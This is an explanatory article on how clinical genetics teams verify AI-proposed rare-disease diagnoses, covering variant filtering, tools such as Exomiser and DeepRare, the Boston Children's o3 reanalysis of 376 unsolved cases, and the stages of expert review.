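# How Clinical Genetics Teams Verify AI Diagnoses They Could Not Have Reached Themselves

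## Rare genetic diagnosis and what AI adds to it

Clinical genetics is the branch of medicine that looks for the cause of a disease in a patient's DNA. Many of its patients have rare diseases, which each affect fewer than 1 person in 2,000. There are more than 7,000 such diseases, about 80% of them genetic, and together they affect over 300 million people, according to *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis and receive wrong ones in the meantime. AI systems now propose causes for some cases that specialists had failed to explain, and the clinical team then has to decide whether to believe an answer it could not reach itself.

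DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters, and a person inherits two copies of it, one from each parent. About 20,000 stretches of DNA, called genes, carry the instructions for making proteins. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, a standard human genome that laboratories use for comparison. Most variants have no noticeable effect, but a few disable a protein or change how much of it the cell makes. One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause a dominant disease, while a recessive disease requires two, which is how two healthy parents can have an affected child. A de novo variant is present in the child but in neither parent.

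Laboratories read DNA mainly by exome sequencing, which covers only the protein-coding parts (between 1% and 2% of the whole), or genome sequencing, which covers nearly all of it. Both methods produce millions of short fragments, which software aligns with a reference genome to list every difference. Where possible, the laboratory sequences a trio, the child and both biological parents, to see which variants are de novo and which parent passed on the others. Clinicians supply the phenotype, meaning the patient's observable features. They often code these features in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms, so that software can match them against published descriptions of diseases.

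### From millions of variants to a handful

A healthy genome may differ from the reference at up to 5 million sites (Sonner, McKenna and colleagues, 2026, *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data*). In a patient with a rare genetic disease, usually one or two variants cause it. In *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis*, Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues (2026) tracked how candidate variants were narrowed down in 29,405 patients of the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British programme for people with rare diseases that standard tests had not explained.

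The project's software first discards unreliable readings and variants with no predicted effect on a protein. It keeps a variant only if its pattern in the family fits the disease or if it looks de novo. It then drops variants with a frequency in the general population above 0.1% for dominant diseases or 1% for recessive ones, because a variant that many healthy people carry cannot explain a severe rare disorder. Finally, it compares the remaining variants with a gene panel, an expert-made list of genes with good evidence linking them to the patient's type of disease. Clinical scientists received a median of one variant per patient, and none for 39.5% of patients.

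Even on this short list, only 9.3% of the variants explained the patient's disease. The list also missed about a fifth of the variants behind the scientists' diagnoses, which they found by looking elsewhere. Its quality depends on which ancestries the reference databases cover. For patients of East African ancestry, the software listed a median of four variants, and only 3.4% of the listed variants were diagnostic. One of the others, in the gene *CHAMP1*, looked promising in a patient with intellectual disability because it was absent from the database that the software consulted. But 2.2% of gene copies in a small East African reference group carried it, which makes it far too common to cause the disorder in question.

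### Why so many patients stay undiagnosed

In that cohort, 19.3% of patients received a full or partial diagnosis. The patients were selected because their cases were hard, but diagnostic rates for rare genetic diseases are also low in general. *aiDIVA* (Boceck, Laugwitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate below 40% for most of these diseases, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that roughly half of patients remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review.

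Some of these patients do not have a genetic disease. Others do, but the test could not detect its cause. Exome sequencing misses most variants outside the coding regions and many large rearrangements, and a mosaic variant, one that only some of the body's cells carry, may give too weak a signal to detect. *RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with two faulty copies of the gene *NBAS*. One copy had a fault in the coding sequence, and the other had a fault deep in a non-coding stretch that disrupted how the cell assembles the gene's message. Finding the second fault took RNA data, a reading of the messages that cells make from their genes.

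In other patients, the sequence data contain the answer but the analysis misses it. Sonner and colleagues reviewed 27 diagnoses from the Northern Irish arm of the 100,000 Genomes Project that the first analysis had missed and a second had found. The gene panel accounted for 23 of the misses, mostly because the evidence for the gene was still too weak when the laboratory ran the analysis. In two cases, the filter had rejected an unusual but real inheritance pattern. In one of these, the father carried the variant in about 30% of his cells and seemed healthy. In the remaining two cases, the clinician had apparently seen the right variant and passed over it. Another group of patients have a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), a suspicious variant that nobody can classify as disease-causing or benign. Laboratories cannot report a VUS as the cause of a disease.

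### Scores, ranked lists and arguments

Genetics teams use AI at several points in this process, and the output they review differs a good deal between types of system.

Variant effect predictors such as CADD, REVEL and AlphaMissense give a score that estimates how damaging a variant is, based on clues such as how little that stretch of DNA or protein has changed during evolution. SpliceAI gives a similar score for variants that disrupt the assembly of a gene's message. Boceck and colleagues measured several of these tools by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AlphaMissense reached 0.96 on one test set and 0.84 on another, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing which test produced it. The scores also don't take the patient into account,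 so a variant gets the same score in a sick child as in a healthy adult. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Treccarichi, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) warns that the tools can be partly redundant and that high scores from several of them are not independent evidence of harm.

Phenotype-driven rankers use the patient's clinical features to rank candidate variants. Exomiser, first released in 2014, combines each variant's rarity and predicted damage with a measure of how well the patient's HPO terms fit what researchers know about the gene from human disease, animal models and interacting proteins. Its accuracy depends mostly on this fit. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* reports that, in 134 patients with retinal disease, Exomiser ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases with the HPO terms and in 3% without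 them. On 4,877 known diagnoses from the 100,000 Genomes Project, its top five candidates included the right one 92% of the time. Its precision was 0.18, close to the maximum of 0.20 for a list of five with one right answer. AI-MARRVEL, a newer ranker that learns its weighting from data, is not uniformly better. Boceck and colleagues found that it ranked the right variant first in 50% to 60% of 3,041 solved cases, but it gained little when lower-ranked candidates were also counted, and Exomiser then overtook it for most types of inheritance.

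Systems built on large language models produce a prose argument that connects the variant, the inheritance pattern and the patient's features, often with citations. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a patient whose case shows all three kinds of output. The patient had stiff muscles, a small head, an underdeveloped cerebellum and raised lactate in the brain, and the cause was the gene *VARS2*. CADD scored the two *VARS2* variants at 27.8 and 12.6, and two variants in *ANO5*, a muscle-disease gene, at 26.7 and 1.6, so the scores did little to show which gene was responsible. AI-MARRVEL ranked *ANO5* first and *VARS2* twenty-sixth. LA-MARRVEL, which has a language model re-read AI-MARRVEL's list, moved *VARS2* to first place, on the grounds that raised brain lactate points to a failure of the cell's energy supply, as occurs in *VARS2* disease, and that *ANO5* disease looks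 nothing like the patient's condition.

An argument of this sort is easier to examine than a score, but not necessarily more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a language model given only a prompt ranked the right gene first just 12% to 15% of the time, compared with about 50% for Exomiser and 78% for the combined system. But in the combined system, the language model demoted the right gene in roughly 8% to 10% of the patients for whom AI-MARRVEL had already ranked it first, so a reviewer of those cases would have read a reasoned explanation for the wrong gene.

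### DeepRare against five physicians

The best-known claim that AI outperforms specialists at this work concerns DeepRare, a system that Zhao and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026. DeepRare has three layers. The central layer is a language model (DeepSeek-V3 by default) that coordinates the work on each case and stores the information gathered. The middle layer consists of smaller programs that do tasks such as turning clinical notes into HPO terms, searching the literature, finding similar patients and analysing DNA. These programs call other tools, including Exomiser. The outer layer is the source material, made up of medical papers, disease catalogues and 67,795 earlier cases.

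For each patient, DeepRare collects evidence and drafts a list of possible diseases. It then searches again for each disease on the list and tries to rule it out. If it rules out every disease, it goes back and searches more deeply. Otherwise, it writes an explanation for each remaining disease, with links. Physicians checked the accuracy of these links in a separate exercise.

To compare DeepRare with physicians, Zhao and colleagues drew 200 past cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and removed those that the physicians thought had too little documentation, which left 163. DeepRare and five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare disease received the same HPO terms from each patient's outpatient notes. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI, and could name up to five diseases per case.

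| | Right at first attempt | Right within five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Physicians (average) | 54.6% | 65.6% |

The gap at first attempt is about 16 patients in 163. This is a real result, but there are several reasons to read it narrowly. The cases were retrospective, so nobody examined a patient, asked a parent a question or ordered a test, all of which experienced physicians are good at and DeepRare cannot do. The physicians could also list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, which would tend to lower their score in the right-hand column. DeepRare's case bank included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. Neither side saw any DNA, so the test covered recognising a disease from a list of features, not interpreting a genome.

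DeepRare was much more accurate when it had DNA data. On 168 Xinhua records with exome data, its first answer was right in 39.9% of cases from HPO terms alone and in 69.1% with the exome added, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. Accuracy also varied with the source of the cases, and DeepRare's first answer was right for only 29% of records from a Boston hospital.

PhenoBrain, an older program that DeepRare uses as a tool, probably surpassed human experts at diagnosing rare diseases before DeepRare did, although Zhao and colleagues call DeepRare the first computational model to do so. In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, PhenoBrain had the right disease in its top three in 61.3% of test cases, compared with 46.8% for 50 physicians. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes DeepRare as a conceptual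 advance but treats its clinical impact as still unproven.

People who check a system like DeepRare can learn more from its mistakes than from its average performance. Most of its wrong answers would pass a check for false statements. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the right disease, and found that plain factual errors in the reasoning accounted for only 2.5%. In 41%, the reasoning was coherent but gave too much weight to a nonspecific finding and too little to a distinctive one. In another 38.5%, DeepRare chose a disease that closely resembles the true one, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of a disorder of the gene *CTCF*.

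### What "could not have reached" means

Teams miss diagnoses for different reasons, and the reason strongly affects how well they can check a diagnosis from an AI.

Clinical genetics teams often lack the time to find a diagnosis themselves. "The bottleneck is time," says Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital, whose colleagues used an OpenAI model to reanalyse 376 unsolved cases. In Northern Ireland, patients diagnosed through reanalysis had waited a median of 3.8 years since their negative report. When time is the only obstacle, the specialists already have the skills they need. Examining one named variant takes much less work than searching for it among thousands and draws on the same training, so they can check an AI's proposal about as well as a colleague's.

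Lack of breadth is a harder problem. Alan Beggs, who directs the rare-disease centre where Brownstein works, observes that no researcher can keep 8,000 diseases in mind. The knowledge is in print, but the reviewer may never have seen the disease. They can look it up, confirm that the cited papers exist and compare the published features with the patient's. But they may not notice that the AI left out a better candidate, and DeepRare tends to make this kind of error by choosing close mimics of the correct disease. The physicians' defeat in Shanghai was also a problem of breadth, because every one of those patients had a diagnosis on record that somebody had been able to reach.

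Sometimes a team could not have reached a diagnosis because no one had yet linked the relevant gene to disease. Researchers describe some 260 to 280 new genetic diseases a year, so it is worth reanalyzing old data. According to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, a pooled analysis of 29 studies found that reanalysis after about two years diagnosed 10% of the patients whom the first analysis had left without an answer. *GREGoR* attributes such successes largely to disease genes discovered in the interval. Once a discovery is published, the team's remaining difficulty is a lack of time or breadth of knowledge.

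When an AI proposes a link between a gene and a disease that nobody has published, no reference work can settle whether the link is real, and no specialist can vouch for it from experience. Verifying it requires new evidence from experiments or other families. DeepRare's results do not apply to such cases, because the system discards any disease that it cannot match to an entry in the existing catalogues.

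### The checks a proposal must pass

An AI diagnosis is only a proposal until a team has confirmed it. The steps to a diagnosis are roughly as follows, though not every case needs all of them.

1. Experts read the AI's reasoning, check its sources and compare the proposed disease with the patient.
2. They classify the variant under the ACMG/AMP framework, the rules by which clinical laboratories combine evidence. Only "pathogenic" (about 99% certainty) and "likely pathogenic" (about 90%) allow a laboratory to report the variant as the cause.
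3. If the evidence falls short, a functional test can measure what the variant does to RNA, a protein, a cell or an organism.
4. Segregation analysis shows whether the variant and the disease travel together through the family.
5. For a gene with no established link to disease, researchers must first show that faults in it cause the disease at all, which usually means finding unrelated patients.
6. An accredited laboratory confirms that the patient really carries the variant, and the clinical team returns the result to the family.

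## From 376 unsolved cases to 18 diagnoses: the Boston Children's study

Jaech and colleagues, a team from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI, published *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. They took AI proposals for 376 unsolved cases through these checks, up to the point where families received a result, and reached 18 diagnoses (4.8% of the cases).

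Some of the 376 cases had remained unsolved despite repeated analysis, while others may only have needed a second look with newer knowledge. Many had already gone through several commercial or hospital analyses and a discussion among specialists. But in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded panel with three of the co-authors, Alan Beggs said his centre had accumulated 10 to 15 years of data, and staff had last looked at many of the cases years earlier and never had the chance to go back.

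### From half a million rows to a few candidates

By Beggs's account, a patient's variant list starts at about 500,000 rows, each describing one variant in 20 to 30 columns. After an analyst removes the common variants, several thousand remain, sometimes as many as 10,000, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes.

This filtered table was the core of each case file. For each variant, it listed the rarity, the predicted effect on the protein, the signal quality in each family member, and the classification in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories submit their interpretations of variants. The team added the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, and in some cases a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. Most files covered a trio. The team removed identifying details before giving anything to the model.

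The model was o3 Deep Research, a version of OpenAI's o3 that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with sources. The researchers asked it to name the one gene that most plausibly explained each case and to explain how that gene fit the patient's features, the inheritance pattern and the literature. Processing a case took about six to ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The report usually listed two to six possible variants, and Beggs added that "maybe none is the right answer".

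The team did this work in 2025 with o3, which has long since had stronger successors. Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI researcher on the panel, did not recall testing any other model. He also credited much of the result to how the data was prepared, since the model never had to process a raw genome or a full medical record.

### A definition fixed in advance

Jaech and colleagues set the criteria for a diagnosis before the analysis. The variant had to be classified as "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic" under the ACMG/AMP framework. A laboratory certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the US quality rules for testing human samples, had to confirm that the patient carried the variant. The clinical team then had to return the result to the family. At least two team members reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus.

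A fixed definition of a diagnosis is important in this field because many findings fall just short of one. The model also suggested that the gene *S1PR1* might be involved in vitiligo, which greatly interested the researchers but could not count as a diagnosis. Looser standards give larger numbers. Three weeks before the paper appeared, OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), a customer story about the hospital's wider use of AI, reported more than 40 diagnoses without defining what counted as one. The hospital's own sequencing programme has a finding in 35% of analysed cases, according to *Hospital-wide access to genomic data advanced pediatric rare disease research*, but that figure includes findings still under investigation.

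### Trial runs on solved cases

Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team tested the workflow on patients whose diagnoses it already knew. OpenAI reports results for three groups. The model identified the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases with various rare conditions, and the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. The third group was 15 genomes from long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in much longer fragments than the usual method. The model identified the right gene in all 15 but found both disease-causing copies in only 12.

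These scores (94%, 79% and 100% for the gene) probably overstate how well the model would do on new cases, because the team used the trial cases to improve the prompt. Shringarpure said on the panel that the model made some of the same technical mistakes as human analysts, such as trusting a variant that too few DNA fragments supported. After the researchers added warnings about these mistakes to the prompt, the share of correct answers rose to 80% or 90%. The ClinVar column may also have raised the scores. Laboratories often deposit a variant in ClinVar once they have classified it, so the file for a solved case could contain a strong hint that an unsolved case would lack.

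The more basic difference is that every trial case had an answer. A model that always names a gene can score very well on such a set, but that score doesn't measure how the model behaves when there is nothing to find.

During the trials, Catherine Brownstein, the scientific director of the centre's gene discovery group, and her team gave the model 20 solved cases and scored 19 of its answers as correct. "When we looked at the one that it got wrong, we were wrong," she says in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026). The patient had two genetic conditions, and the model had found both, while the team had stopped at the first.

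The answer key comes from specialists, so a model answer better than theirs counts as an error. The remedy is to reopen the case whenever the model and the key disagree, as the Boston team did. But this misses mistakes that the model and the specialists share. If both had made the same mistake in one of the other 19 cases, perhaps by stopping at the same well-known gene, the team would have had no reason to recheck it.

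### The 18 diagnoses

The team then ran the workflow on four groups of unsolved cases.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8% to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
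| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9% to 7.5% |

The confidence intervals for the smaller groups are wide. Two diagnoses in 15 psychosis cases would be consistent with a true rate as low as 3% or as high as 35%. The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, which are less likely to have a single-gene explanation. Without that group, the yield would be 16 in 176, or 9%.

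Teams elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these had not reached the research record that the Boston reviewers were using. Jaech and colleagues call these cases "rediscoveries" and list them as a secondary output, which could suggest that they came on top of the 18. OpenAI's account and NBC News's *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* both count them among the 18. The paper's abstract fits this reading, because it describes the 18 as "new local diagnoses", meaning new to the Boston record. That leaves 11 diagnoses that nobody is known to have made before, or 2.9% of the 376 cases, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 5%.

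The rediscoveries are useful evidence because they were an accidental blind test. The model and the reviewers did not have the outside team's answer, yet they reached the same one. I would not put too much weight on this, since both teams may have relied on the same database entries.

 The test also works in one direction only, because an outside diagnosis that the model missed would still look like an unsolved case.

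It is unclear how much of the yield is due to the model. Brownstein described some of the diagnoses as "plain as day." In these cases, the patient had a known pathogenic variant in a gene that nobody had linked to the disease when the case first came in. Any reanalysis with an up-to-date gene list would probably have caught those. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also bring single-digit gains, so 4.8% is about what careful manual reanalysis achieves. The model's advantage may be that a hospital can afford to run it on every old case, and again the following year.

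For some patients, the reanalysis came many years after their symptoms began. A woman named Kyra began to lose strength at nine and needed a ventilator and a wheelchair by 13. The team traced her illness to a variant in the gene *HSPB8* and diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal protein builds up in the muscles. A genetic counsellor phoned her with the diagnosis about a week before her 28th birthday. ABC News, citing a patient charity, reports that 60 cases of the condition have been published.

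### A deletion that was not in the file

In one of the early psychosis cases, the model proposed a variant that was not listed in its input table. The child had heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems, and the table contained a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model connected the two and suggested a 22q11.2 deletion, a missing piece of the chromosome that causes DiGeorge syndrome. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

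The model's reasoning is easy to reconstruct. When a person is missing one of the two copies of a region, the sequencer collects about half the usual number of fragments there, and software that expects two copies can mark the readings as unreliable. An analyst would normally discard such rows as noise. Specialists know the diagnosis well, so the hard part was noticing it. Once the model had suggested the deletion, a laboratory could test for it directly, so the team did not have to trust the model's interpretation of the noise.

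Although the prompt asked for a single gene, the model sometimes named two, which proved useful. In one patient, variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped explain a mixture of muscle and developmental problems. In another, the explanation was digenic, meaning it depended on variants in both *TTN* and *SRPK3*.

### Choosing which proposals to pursue

Reviewers cannot investigate every suggestion to the same depth, so the Boston team used the model's confidence scores to help decide where to look first. In the solved cases, the mean minimum score was 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when its answer was wrong or unknown. OpenAI cautions that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. The averages also don't show how much the two groups' scores overlap, so a reviewer can learn little from them about a proposal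 that scored 60.

The reviewers could see these scores while they judged the proposals. Showing the scores makes sense as a way to save time, but it makes them harder to evaluate. Reviewers who investigate high-scoring proposals more thoroughly will confirm more of them even if the score is uninformative, and a correct proposal with a low score may never get the test that would have proved it. A study could separate how informative the scores are from how they influence reviewers by hiding them from one of the two reviewers.

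Two AI tools can agree on a variant that does not explain the patient's disease. *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation* (Moushib, Moreno-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-MARRVEL and AION, a commercial platform, with human analysts on 22 unsolved patients with suspected inherited immune disorders. The tools agreed on four variants that the researchers considered worth discussing. One was the cause of the patient's disease. The researchers dropped another, in *KRAS*, because the patient's condition did not fit the gene. The other two, in *RUNX1* and *TRAF7*, remain of uncertain significance.

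Obtaining another sample is often the quickest way to choose between proposals. *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing* (Pan, Danley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old boy with attacks of paralysis on one side of the body, seizures and intellectual disability. The laboratory's AI platform tagged variants in two genes, *MAPK8IP3* and *ATP1A3*, as "most likely". Both genes cause neurological disease resembling his. His mother carried neither variant. His father's DNA, which arrived later, contained the *MAPK8IP3* variant, and the laboratory downgraded it to likely benign. The *ATP1A3* variant was de novo and became the diagnosis. Across the laboratory's patients, 33% of trios ended with an uncertain result, compared with 55% of patients tested alone.

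### How many proposals are wrong

The Boston researchers did not measure how much work the wrong proposals caused or how much time the clinicians spent, but they plan to in later studies. Beggs described two to six candidates per case, so 376 cases would produce roughly 750 to 2,250 proposals, or one diagnosis for every 40 to 125 of them. Reviewers can probably dismiss many in minutes. Still, the case for the model rests on saving expert time, so a hospital would most want to know how much time the reviews take.

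Other systems give some idea of what to expect. AIVARI Agent uses a language model to decide which variants belong in a patient's clinical report. It investigates each candidate gene in turn and considers all the diseases linked to that gene together. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *AIVARI Agent*, tested it on 300 clinical cases, which contained 6,460 possible pairings of a gene with a disease. They report three measures:

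- Precision, the share of positive calls that are right, was 0.351.
- Sensitivity, the share of truly reportable findings that the system catches, was 0.905.
- Negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are right, was 0.933.

Kang and colleagues calculated precision for single rows and the other two measures for groups, so the figures cannot be combined into one table of correct and incorrect calls. A reviewer would reject nearly two positive calls for each one kept, and about one in 15 negative calls would miss something reportable. AIVARI Agent was still a large improvement on the existing pipeline. On the 235 cases that both systems had analysed, its sensitivity was 33 percentage points higher and its negative predictive value 40 points higher.

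Precision depends on the patients as well as the tool. Let π be the share of cases that contain an answer the tool could find, Se its sensitivity, and Sp its specificity, which is the share of cases without an answer in which it correctly stays silent. Then

precision = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)).

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If half the cases contain a findable answer, 90% of the tool's proposals are right. If only 5% of cases do, 32% of its proposals are right, even though the tool hasn't changed. A hospital reviewing its old unsolved cases is in the second situation, so accuracy figures from solved cases will make the tool's proposals look more trustworthy than they are.

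Moushib and colleagues found that most of the wrong proposals were damaging variants that did not explain the patient's disease. In the 22 immune patients, the two tools produced 14 strong candidates. Thirteen were pathogenic or likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP framework, but only one of the 14 accounted for a patient's illness. It was a de novo variant in *FAM111B*, in a patient referred for eczema, breathing trouble and repeated staphylococcal infections, who turned out to have an unusual form of a skin, muscle and lung disorder.

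Most of the others were harmless to the people who carried them. Nine of the 14 were single altered copies of genes for recessive diseases, and healthy people commonly carry a few of these. Two more were medically relevant but were not the diagnosis. One patient had a *BRCA1* variant, which required follow-up because it raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but it did not explain her immune problems. Another had a *G6PD* variant that lowered the activity of an enzyme in his red blood cells without making him anaemic.

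A "pathogenic" variant can cause a disease, but whether it caused a particular patient's disease is a separate judgement. In this group, that judgement ruled out 12 of the 13 variants classified as pathogenic. I think this distinction is the most useful warning in the comparison for anyone who reviews such proposals.

Ruling them out may still take less time than searching by hand. Moushib and colleagues estimate from experience that a difficult case takes four to eight hours to analyze manually and one to two with the AI tools, but nobody timed the work.

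### How often the tools miss the answer

Pan and colleagues provide the largest set of figures on missed answers. Their laboratory in Pittsburgh has used Emedgene, a commercial AI platform, since 2021. They reviewed 822 consecutive patients aged 18 or under, of whom 181 (22%) received a definite diagnosis and 325 (40%) had an uncertain result. The paper's subtitle gives 822 as the number of diagnoses, but that is the number of patients reviewed.

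In the fully diagnosed patients, the laboratory had reported 152 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants of the kind that the platform ranks. The platform flagged 150 of them, or 98.7%. It placed 114 in its "most likely" group (the top ten) and the other 36 in a longer list of up to about 200 variants. The lowest of the 150 ranked 66th. A reviewer who stopped after the top ten would have missed a quarter of the 152 variants.

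Both unflagged variants were in genes with a pseudogene, a nearly identical copy elsewhere in the genome. DNA fragments from the two copies are easy to confuse, so the variants appeared in only 11% and 15% of the fragments, below the laboratory's 20% threshold. Each patient's disease was so distinctive that the analysts knew which gene to suspect, and they found the variants by switching off the filters and searching that gene. If the symptoms had been vaguer, they would have had no reason to do this.

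The 98.7% probably overstates how often the platform finds the true cause. Analysts saw its suggestions during their first review of each case, and the figure covers only variants that somebody eventually reported. If both the platform and the analysts missed a variant, the patient was recorded as undiagnosed and the miss was not counted. The laboratory's own filters were a partial safeguard. Of the 477 variants reported in uncertain cases, they picked up 30 that the platform had not tagged. Pan and colleagues had no comparison with their results before 2021, so they could not say whether the platform had increased the number of diagnoses.

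The immune study avoids part of this problem because human analysts searched the same genomes separately. Moushib and colleagues list 15 variants in known immune genes that might be relevant. The analysts picked out ten and the tools nine, with only four in common. The analysts found a variant in *AIRE* that neither tool had prioritised. The patient had inherited it from her father, who had vitiligo and patchy hair loss, both typical of *AIRE* disease, but it did not clearly explain her shortage of T cells. The analysts, in turn, passed over the *RUNX1* and *TRAF7* variants, which lay outside the usual immune genes. Since 21 of the 22 patients still have no conclusive diagnosis, nobody can say which of these omissions were mistakes.

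One patient had inherited a rare variant in the gene *SH2B3* from each parent, a pattern that fits a recently described recessive autoimmune disease. AION flagged one of the two variants but labelled the other benign. It relied on OMIM, a standard catalogue of genes and diseases, which did not yet include the recessive disease. AI-MARRVEL prioritised neither variant. Laboratory experiments on the two variants are under way.

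### What an empty result means

The study ended without a diagnosis for 358 of the 376 Boston cases. These patients may still have a genetic disease, and the model may have named the right gene for some of them.

Some causes were missing from the file because the Boston team did not systematically look for large rearrangements, repeated stretches of DNA that have grown too long, faults deep in non-coding regions, or mosaic variants. The 22q11.2 deletion was an exception because it happened to leave a trace. Other causes do not change the DNA letters. In Pan and colleagues' series, 34 patients arrived with a partial diagnosis from an earlier test, and exome sequencing confirmed 32. The other two had known imprinting disorders, which affect how the body uses the maternal and paternal copies of certain genes and which the exome analysis could not detect.

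In other cases, the right variant may be in the file, but the evidence to confirm it is missing. The gene may have no published link to disease yet, or the variant may remain a VUS because the parents are unavailable or nobody has done the experiment. The *SH2B3* patient is in this position today. A reviewer who rejects such a proposal for lack of evidence is right under the rules, but has not shown that the proposal is false.

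An empty result should only slightly lower a doctor's estimate of the chance that a disease is genetic. Suppose an unsolved patient has a 10% chance of a genetic cause that the workflow could find, a 50% chance of one that it could not, and a 40% chance of no genetic cause, and that the workflow finds 80% of the findable causes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. After an empty result, the chance of a findable cause falls from 10% to about 2%, while the chance of a genetic cause the workflow could not find rises from 50% to about 54%. The total chance that the disease is genetic therefore falls only from 60% to about 57%.

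Rerunning the same model on the same file will mostly address the findable 2%. To find the hidden causes, a team needs different data or newer knowledge, and the Manton Center pursues both. In *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey*, Brownstein, Madden and colleagues (2026) combine long-read sequencing and RNA data with repeated reanalysis of cases that earlier tests left unsolved.

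## Expert review of the AI's reasoning and sources

Expert review usually has two stages. A laboratory scientist, often called a variant analyst or curator, first examines the variant and the published evidence. A larger group then meets to consider whether the variant explains the patient's condition. The group normally includes a clinical geneticist who has seen the patient, a laboratory geneticist, a genetic counsellor and sometimes a specialist in the affected organ.

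The laboratory issues the report. In the United States, a laboratory director board-certified in genetics normally signs it. In Britain, a registered clinical scientist writes it and a second one authorises it. The clinician does not sign the classification but can decide that the finding doesn't fit the patient. Groups that classify variants for public use decide collectively. At ClinGen, a US-funded resource that evaluates genes and variants, members can score the evidence together and approve the classification.

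In *Accelerating Variant Interpretation with Large Reasoning Models*, Murugan puts the time to review a hard variant at about 80 minutes. Software can use databases to settle some of the 28 criteria in the ACMG/AMP framework, such as how common the variant is. The criteria that require someone to read papers take longer, and *Evidence Aggregator* (2025) points out that many rare variants have little well-established evidence.

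### What a reviewer checks

The reviewer starts with the variant call, because the rest of the argument is irrelevant if the patient does not carry the variant. They open the aligned DNA fragments in a viewer and count how many contain the change. If one of a person's two gene copies has the variant, about half the fragments should show it, though chance makes the number vary. With 20 fragments, such a variant appears in four or fewer only about 0.6% of the time, so a count of four suggests an error or a mosaic variant. With eight fragments, it appears in three or fewer 36% of the time, so a count of three means very little. The Boston model was given only a table summarising this evidence, so a reviewer who looks at the fragments has information the model did not.

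The reviewer next checks the cited papers, and needs the full text because abstracts leave out much of the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) found that 61% of the clinically relevant claims in CIViC, a public database of cancer variants, depend on results or tables missing from the abstract.

The reviewer searches the paper's full text for the variant, which may appear under an older name because the numbering depends on which version of the gene's RNA transcript the researchers used. Sometimes the paper describes a different variant in the same gene, or the same variant in a patient with another disease. If the variant is there, the reviewer counts the patients who have both the variant and a matching phenotype, and checks whether another paper describes the same family, to avoid counting patients twice.

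Experts do not always agree on what a passage shows. Reisle and colleagues had 13 specialists judge whether extracts from papers supported a claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. The specialists agreed 77.9% of the time and seldom read the same extract in opposite ways. In 88.1% of the disagreements, one specialist thought the extract gave too little information and another thought it gave enough.

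The third task is to compare the patient with the proposed disease. A feature is useful to the extent that it is more common in that disease than in the alternatives:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | proposed disease) / P(feature | rival disease).

Suppose that 90% of patients with the proposed disease have developmental delay, and so do 80% of patients with the rival. The ratio is 1.1, so the feature barely helps. A finding that occurs in 30% of patients with the proposed disease and 0.3% with the rival has a ratio of 100, even though most patients with the proposed disease lack it. (These figures are invented.)

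DeepRare's most common mistake was to weigh clinical findings wrongly. In one case Zhao and colleagues describe, it put too much weight on antinuclear antibodies, which many healthy people have, and too little on a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which is characteristic of the bone disease hypophosphatasia. The reviewer therefore has to check how much weight the system gave each finding, as well as whether its facts are correct.

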